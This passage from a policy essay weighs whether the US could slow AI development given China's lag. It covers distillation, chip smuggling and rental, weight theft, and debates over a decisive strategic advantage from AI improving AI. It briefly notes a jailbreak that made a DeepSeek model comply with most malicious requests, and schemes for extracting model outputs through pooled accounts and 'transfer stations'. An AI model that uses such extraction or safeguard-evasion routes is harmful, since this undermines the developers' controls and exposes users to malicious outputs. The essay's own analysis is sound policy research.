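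The list also consists of cases that someone went looking for. Nobody knows how many technologies governments were tempted to build, so we can't work out from 160 abandoned ones what proportion they abandon. Some entries are also weak examples of restraint. Maas mentions that electric cars lost popularity in the United States after 1900 because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. The United States gave up a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, but communications satellites could do the job better.

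Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms is the most famous weak example. Maas includes a 250-year ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. Noel Perrin popularized the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), where he argued that the Japanese had used guns on a large scale and then returned to the sword. Other historians dispute this. The shoguns restricted who could make and own guns, but lords kept them in their arsenals and farmers used them against animals. The long peace after the civil wars may explain why soldiers used guns so little. Even if Perrin was right, Japan had few foreign enemies for most of this time, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

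AI Impacts has tried to choose its cases more strictly. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that someone expected to profit from but did not pursue, because of harm that would mostly have fallen on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.
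- **Nuclear power.** Several countries have banned it or regulated it so heavily that they burn more coal, at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- **Challenge trials.** Drug companies could have tested COVID-19 vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. Ethics committees don't usually allow this, and nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had already passed ordinary tests.

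These cases show that people will give up enormous benefits when a technology seems wrong or dangerous to them. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. But the group doubts that anyone in particular was strongly tempted to go ahead. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier, and most of the health benefits of nuclear power go to people who don't own the power stations. AI companies, by contrast, expect to collect a large share of AI's value, and their governments expect to share in the power it brings.

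Maas also lists features that have helped countries hold back alone. Some technologies took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and some were already unpopular with the public. He thinks AI has these features only weakly or not at all. AI already earns money at every stage of development, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes that development as spread over tens of companies and countries. The history is therefore better evidence that the spread of technologies isn't inevitable in general than that anyone will give up AI.

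### Delaying a technology without preventing it

Much of this history is about preventing a technology altogether, but most people who want to slow AI want it to arrive later. In his 1945 letter, Teller treated delay as a poor substitute for prevention. Delay may still be enough if people can do something useful with the extra years.

McNamara defended the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests by telling the Senate that it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons even where it couldn't stop it. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), some defenders of later efforts to limit these weapons say that the speed of their spread matters as much as the number of countries that have them. The slow spread gave governments time to improve export controls and inspections, which were weak at first. Robichaud estimates that it took about three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear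 test, to make them much stronger.

A six-month delay to AI would be worth much less than a three-decade one, which nobody is proposing. Six months could still be enough to test a model properly or to repair the flaws it finds in other software. The benefit would depend on how developers used the time.

Delay can also reduce safety. AI Impacts argues that once countries were building fewer nuclear power stations, engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also opposed experiments that could test whether it is. If using AI is the main way developers learn how it fails, a halt could slow their learning. This objection is weaker against pacing, which doesn't stop development.

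How much a country delays a technology by slowing its own work depends on its lead over its rivals. Suppose the leader is three years ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for one year. If the rival continues at the same speed, the world gets the next major advance a year later and the leader still gets it first. If the leader is only six months ahead, the same pause delays the advance by six months, because the rival gets there first. York thought the United States of 1950 was far enough ahead to pause and still be first. Whether that is true of the United States with AI depends on how large its lead is and on whether its rival would advance as fast without an American model to follow.

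## How quickly does frontier AI reach rival states, and by which routes?

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models are between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less compute, partly through their own research and partly by using American chips and models. A government can restrict some of these routes but can do very little about others.

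### What a gap of seven months means

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap between Chinese and American models most thoroughly. It found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. Just Security gives the same average for the period since 2023.

Such a figure usually measures how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's frontier. The two can differ a lot if an American company has just made an unusually large advance: Chinese models might be seven months behind by the first measure and still need a year to catch up. Someone planning a slowdown needs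 the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. Both gaps also change abruptly because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

The gap doesn't seem to have shrunk steadily. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put it at three to six months in May 2025, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave the same range more than a year later. China may have narrowed the gap somewhat on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports that AISI put it at four to seven months for open-weight models in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But this estimate could miss China's best work, because Chinese companies seem to have begun keeping their strongest models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

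By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap in performance had "effectively closed", as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports, and put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. According to The Next Web (2026), this figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464.

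Arena ratings work like chess ratings. Only the difference in points between two scores is meaningful, because the percentage difference depends on where the scale happens to start. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but the ratings measure what people like in a conversation and are weak evidence of whether a model can work on a large program for days or break into a network.

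A single technical test can also mislead. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai attracted attention by reporting that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent it reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the result, and the test was only one measure of hacking ability.

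Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For example, Anthropic had Mythos for four months before releasing it in June. If a Chinese company released an equally good model in December, the releases would be six months apart, but Anthropic would have had its model for ten months. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this is a personal estimate.

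The gap may also have widened recently. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months because of new obstacles to renting chips and distilling American models. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Part of that difference comes from a change in the index's method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

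### Ideas, people and open weights

A developer with little compute can keep up in three ways, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It can invent better methods than competitors with more compute, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods gives it a chance to overtake them, although catching up makes overtaking easier later. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the others. If both sides become twice as efficient by using the same published technique, the one with more compute stays as far ahead as before.

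Published research therefore speeds up everyone, but it also spares followers the experiments that failed. Sometimes the useful information is just that something works, and export controls can't stop a foreign company from learning that from a successful product. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

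Followers can also buy training material that leaders have already paid to develop. Post-training requires specialised data and simulated tasks for models to practise on. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for the newest of these, and suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Qian reports that Chinese companies still buy such material.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they move between countries, but such moves may be less common than a few famous cases suggest. The head of Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Yet Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less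 compute for trying out new ideas.

Open-weight releases mostly spread capabilities from China to other countries, because Chinese companies publish more of their best models than the leading American ones do. For a country with no frontier developer, downloading a Chinese model is probably the cheapest way to get within a few months of the frontier. American developers benefit too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

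### Distillation

Leading developers have nearly exhausted the text on the internet and now rely more on reinforcement learning, which uses a great deal of compute because a model may fail at a hard task many times before it succeeds. Distillation is attractive because it lets a follower skip many of the failed attempts by training on a leading model's successful answers.

Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. AI companies commonly distil their own models in this way. The experiment shows that a weak model can learn quickly from a much stronger one, but a model already close to the frontier may have less to gain.

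In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. In September Anthropic said that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million exchanged with Alibaba, which mainly sought help with software engineering and other long tasks. Some of the increase could come from better detection.

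In an advisory the same month, three US agencies made broader accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared pools of paid accounts and used resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The Trump administration has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

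ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said that Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Several leading Chinese developers also dispute that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security.

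Anthropic can see the accounts and messages, so it is well placed to know that somebody was collecting its model's answers in bulk. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind each account, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Showing how much the answers improved a finished model is even harder. Chinese models sometimes say they are Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could also learn to do this from the many chatbot answers publicly available online.

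The best evidence that distillation works may come from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven relays another reason from the Chinese outlet LatePost, that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Zhang therefore still thought distillation was useful for catching up.

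American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect people who are trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. It might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result, which suggests it takes the problem seriously. The US agencies also recommend that companies switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

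Anthropic expects people to find ways around these defences. A coding assistant has to send its commands to the customer's computer, so a distiller can still record what the model did, even without the reasoning behind it. Some transfer stations also sell records of their customers' conversations, which a Chinese developer can buy without ever contacting the American company. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives China's AI industry lasting gains, and better defences cannot take back what those developers have already collected.

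### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

China designs and makes AI chips, but not nearly enough of them. Its factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

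Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards that Nvidia makes mainly for games and design. These cards fall just below the limits in the export rules.

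Smugglers bring in other chips. One network relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. In a larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Enforcement can make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, though smugglers may have moved some of that trade elsewhere.

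Renting is the largest of these routes, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's best chips in another country's data centre, and for years this was legal because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

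The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has delayed new releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips. If the reports are right, a change in American rules affected Chinese developers within months, which suggests that a single government can influence how fast AI spreads.

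### Stolen weights

A follower that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in an August 2026 report on preparing for AI that automates AI research that well-resourced, state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. This is a judgement about what hackers could do, not a report of a known theft.

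A country seven months behind could catch up in a day by stealing a frontier model, so a successful theft would make any measured lead a poor guide to the future. The country would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would have to improve the model itself or steal the next one. IFP thinks a model able to automate AI research would be the most tempting target, because the thief could use it to automate its own research. IFP recommends a highly secure government data centre and cites estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial version. That is very little by AI industry standards, though protecting every frontier company's data centres would cost far more.

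### From compute to months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP also estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 months of what would otherwise be an American lead of about 13 months. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad, and IFP estimated the 13-month lead from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It based the 6.5-month figure partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments.

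Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so an advantage of 16 times is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. In general:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the roughly seven that Epoch measured. But if distillation closes the whole difference, then published ideas, cheaper data and Chinese ingenuity have together achieved almost nothing. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together save more than 6.5 months, and that the true gap is about nine. If so, Chinese companies would be more than 15 months behind without American help, and compute explains only 13 of those months. Either one of the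 estimates is wrong or the Americans have other advantages, such as better data or more experienced staff.

IFP's August report has different figures: an American compute advantage of about 10 times, a lead of about 8 months, and about 7 more months that stopping distillation could add. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so a 15-month lead without distillation would make each doubling worth about 4.5 months. In both versions distillation roughly halves the lead, but the time gained from more compute differs. IFP attributes the 7 months to "a US industry estimate", and the American AI industry wants the government to act against distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

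These numbers depend on several assumptions that may not hold. A doubling of compute may not be worth the same number of months each time, especially if AI begins to speed up AI research. Companies in one country may use their chips more skillfully than those in the other, or devote a different share of them to serving customers. The exact compute ratio is also unknown. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times. By the formula above, that range gives a lead of 11 to 22 months before any distillation.

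The calculation also treats distillation as a substitute for compute, but Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that companies distill mainly because they lack good data. If so, a company cut off from Claude might replace part of what it lost by buying data or paying experts to write it, without needing more chips.

The formula is rough but useful for comparing routes. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only 10 times as much, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. These routes therefore increase China's compute by a factor of five to ten, which is equivalent to 7.5 to 11 months at 3.25 months per doubling. Foreign chips may have helped China at least as much as distillation has.

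It also follows that any policy that doubles China's compute shortens the United States' lead by about three months. David Sacks said that every month counts, but as White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

### How much did China invent?

The contrary view is that Chinese companies have kept up mainly by being good at AI. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and AI Under Heaven judges that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficiency and practical use than about reaching AGI, partly because they lack chips and capital.

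On this view, DeepSeek's low costs showed its skill. It reported spending $5.6 million to train the model that made it famous, far less than its American competitors spent. The US agencies reply that this figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

Epoch's Anson Ho doubts that companies with little compute will find better methods faster than companies with a lot, because finding them takes experiments, which require compute. Anthropic makes the same argument. It is persuasive about progress as a whole, but a company short of chips also has more reason to look for ways to save them. Chinese companies could well be ahead in efficiency but behind in capability. When they publish their methods, though, American companies can use them too, so the gap stays the same.

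The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* claims that the steady gap between American and Chinese models is evidence of copying. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind, which the institute says fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent invention. But by IFP's reasoning, the gap would also stay steady if China had a constant fraction of America's compute and used it equally well, so we can't tell from a steady gap which explanation is right.

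The new restrictions may provide a better test of how much Chinese developers need distillation. If distillation has become much harder and Chinese models still keep pace over the next year, their developers needed it less than IFP thinks. If the gap grows to a year or more, IFP was probably right. Zhipu's delays are an early sign of dependence on American chips, but not necessarily on American models. Both kinds of restriction arrived at about the same time, so their effects will be hard to tell apart.

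tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, and for that the split matters more than the size of the gap today.

### Having the best model and making the most of it

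These measurements are all about who has the most capable models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first with an invention matters less to a country's power than people usually think. He writes about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and come to be used in most parts of an economy. Ding thinks the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, which usually takes decades. A common theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating the newest and most profitable industry.

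In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States became the world's strongest economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American manufacturers used in one industry after another. The United States didn't have the best scientists, but it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the new machines to work.

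Diffusion in Ding's sense happens within a country, and it can be much slower than diffusion between countries. A Chinese company may match an American model in seven months, while factories and hospitals in both countries take many years to reorganise their work around it. If national power depends mainly on that slower process, a lead of a few months in models matters much less than the race argument assumes, and having the best model would not guarantee staying ahead. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

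Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, but some uses of AI can matter without spreading through an economy. Anthropic believes a government could put a new AI capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones to use within weeks. A model that automated AI research would only have to spread through one company to increase that company's lead. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that discoveries companies and universities make with AI will quickly reach America's rivals too, so the US government has only a short time to turn them into better defences or weapons.

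## Are the United States and China running the same race?

A gap of seven months matters most if both countries are trying to build the same thing and the first to build it gains something the other can't take back. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, call this a definite race. Like a marathon, it has a finish line and a permanent result, and only the order at the finish counts. An indefinite race has no finish, and each side tries never to be behind. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either country could make up a lost year by building more battleships.

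The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, titled "Winning the Race", treats the contest as having a definite end. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's comparison with the space race, which had an obvious end when Americans landed on the Moon. But some people who want the United States to stay ahead disagree. Anthropic warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Prasad and Welch also call the AI race indefinite, and argue that this is why the United States must not fall behind even briefly.

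### Why Washington wants to win

American politicians of both parties have described losing the AI race as a disaster. According to Arbel and Tokson, Vice President J. D. Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer said that a country behind in AI would be behind everywhere. When Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which means he would accept some risk of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions to move faster.

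These statements show that Washington believes it is in a race, but they are poor evidence of what China is doing. Anthropic makes a more detailed case with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped most distillation and built a lead of 12 to 24 months. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China is more willing to discuss safety. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

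Anthropic's main fear is repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. The company also says that the Chinese army has acquired DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a model that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

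These are good reasons to care who leads. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, and its two scenarios leave out many possible outcomes, including an American lead that ends in loss of control of AI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, a critic accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question.

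### What China is aiming for

Some Chinese companies openly share the goals of American ones. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the first stage, AI learns from humans, in the second it acts on their behalf, and in the third it improves itself and surpasses them. He called artificial general intelligence only the beginning. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

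The Chinese government is ambitious too. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is also trying to make nearly everything needed to produce advanced chips, an effort that Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, compares to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Within one or two years, Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (wafers are the silicon discs from which chips are cut).

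But a government would want its own chips even if it had no interest in AGI, once a rival had shown that it could cut off the supply. Spending is a better measure of how hard China is competing. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, about twelve times as much. Beijing also told its companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government rushing to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do. Beijing may, however, expect a long contest in which having its own chips will matter more than a few months' progress now.

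Chan says Chinese policymakers are aiming for AI that improves manufacturing, medicine, education and public services, rather than for AGI, with special attention to robots. The main policy for this is "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to raise the use of AI devices and agents above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By December 2026 more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers were using AI, according to a ministry official quoted in Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026).

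Beijing has even tried to restrain some investment. In July 2025 Xi Jinping warned local governments against investing too much, and a month later an official at the state planning agency promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI (Fortune, 2025). They feared a repeat of the electric car industry, where too many factories had driven down prices. Their concern was waste, so it doesn't show that Beijing would slow down for safety.

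Alvin Wang Graylin, who has worked in the technology industry for decades, goes further than Chan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says that perhaps one or two Chinese laboratories share the American obsession with AGI, while the government wants "good enough" AI in as many businesses as possible. He says China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does, and so rejects the claim that it would never slow down. By his count, Chinese authorities have checked 700 or 800 models before release, and companies there can be liable for harm their models cause.

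That is good evidence that Beijing will put obligations on its AI companies during a competition, but weaker evidence that it worries about the same dangers as Amodei, since the checks cover propaganda as well as safety. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

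AI Plus is more informative than most official statements, because thousands of local officials have to act on it and the government gains little by misleading them. It doesn't rule out a secret programme alongside it, like the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat. China's priorities also partly reflect its shortage of chips and capital, so they could change if either became plentiful. A shock could change them too. One Chinese security analyst reacted to Mythos by comparing China to someone sharpening a sword while the enemy sets up a machine gun.

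The evidence fits two overlapping contests better than a single race. Companies in both countries are competing to build the best models, and some hope to reach superintelligence. The two governments compete over military power, chips and economic growth, but only the US government regularly speaks as if the first to reach some level of AI would win everything.

### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

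In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace of AI development and tighter controls on chip sales to China. The Chinese government paid more attention to the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

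Three days later the same newspaper published an article by Qi in which Chinese experts argued that Amodei and the American officials who rejected his proposal both wanted to keep China behind. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Americans who make the race argument say much the same about China.

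State media choose their experts, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. Scholars at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance read an earlier Anthropic proposal more carefully. They noted that the company described a conditional pause, in which well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop together and verify one another's compliance, and that the pause would need both the United States and China.

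Beijing's complaint also has some substance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. In August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster set a condition: Washington must first prove that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected.

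Chinese leaders do talk about the danger Amodei fears. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that governments must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should ensure AI always remains under human control. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

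MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, compiled its list to show that China is willing to talk. But a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would bind the country ahead, and Xi gives up nothing by warning of danger. The new "superintelligence" dialogue between the two governments is also a weak test of his sincerity, because none of the aims that Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists would slow AI development. They include preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing models and reporting serious incidents.

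### What the winner would get

The best argument for valuing even a short lead is that AI may soon improve AI. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become able to do AI research, and that this makes progress ten times as fast. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes what would otherwise have been five years of progress. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but the difference between the two countries' models is now ten times as large. If the leader can use that difference to disable its rival's weapons or seize control of its computer networks, its temporary lead becomes permanent. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

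Critics have attacked most steps of the argument. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate so much. Each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so even tireless AI researchers might soon run short of chips and electricity. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, which could help it at that stage.

Graylin objects that intelligence isn't knowledge. He says a mind with an IQ of a million would know little about the world if it sat in a room and saw only game shows. It would need experiments to discover anything new, and experiments take time. His argument is convincing for medicines, materials and manufactured weapons, but less so for hacking, where a model can run its experiments inside a computer, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into AISI's hardest network.

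Even a country with much better AI might not be able to defeat one with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so an American AI could not simply hack them. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely. They also argue that racing makes nuclear war and other catastrophes more likely.

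This objection should also reassure Americans who fear losing. If China's missiles would protect it from an American superintelligence, American submarines would offer some protection from a Chinese one, making the subjugation that Vance described less likely. Nobody can be sure, because AI might help find those submarines or shoot down missiles. But a government that thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack first, so getting close to superintelligence becomes more dangerous the more decisive its advantage looks.

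Arbel and Tokson add that a lead lasts only if the leader uses it. Unless the United States attacked China or threatened it into permanent submission, China would go on developing AI and eventually catch up. American officials who speak of winning rarely say they would do either. A defender of the race can answer that the United States needs the lead only to prevent China from attacking or subduing it. That aim is coherent, but staying close enough to deter an attack would serve it almost as well as a large lead.

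Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, accept for the sake of argument that the prize is enormous, but still advise against racing when the countries are level. They imagine a ten-mile footrace where the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running may be sensible for someone who starts half a mile from the finish when the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who start at the same line should agree to cancel the race. Extra effort also achieves least when the two are level, because each can match the other.

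The comparison is good but incomplete, because each government would need some way of knowing that the other had stopped. The United States also has a modest lead and much more compute, whereas the comparison puts the runners level, half a mile from the end. A government with those advantages may easily overestimate its chances.

Smaller gains from winning the race are more plausible. Prasad and Welch fear that even a brief Chinese lead could tempt Xi to attack Taiwan, if he expected the opportunity to pass. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder. One example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. But Japan attacked because it expected its position to get worse. By the same reasoning, China might feel the most pressure to act if the United States were pulling away.

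In business, a lead in AI may not last long enough to be worth much. Arbel and Tokson note that customers can switch models easily and that companies keep overtaking one another. Users also care about price and reliability, which gives cheaper Chinese models a chance to compete. If so, a lead of some months has the same kind of value in AI as in other industries, and a government can weigh it against safety, as it does with medicines or cars.

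### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice built nuclear weapons out of fear of a rival that was much further behind than Americans thought. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The worry was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered how to split uranium the previous winter and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. By 1942 some scientists in the American project feared that the Germans were ahead.

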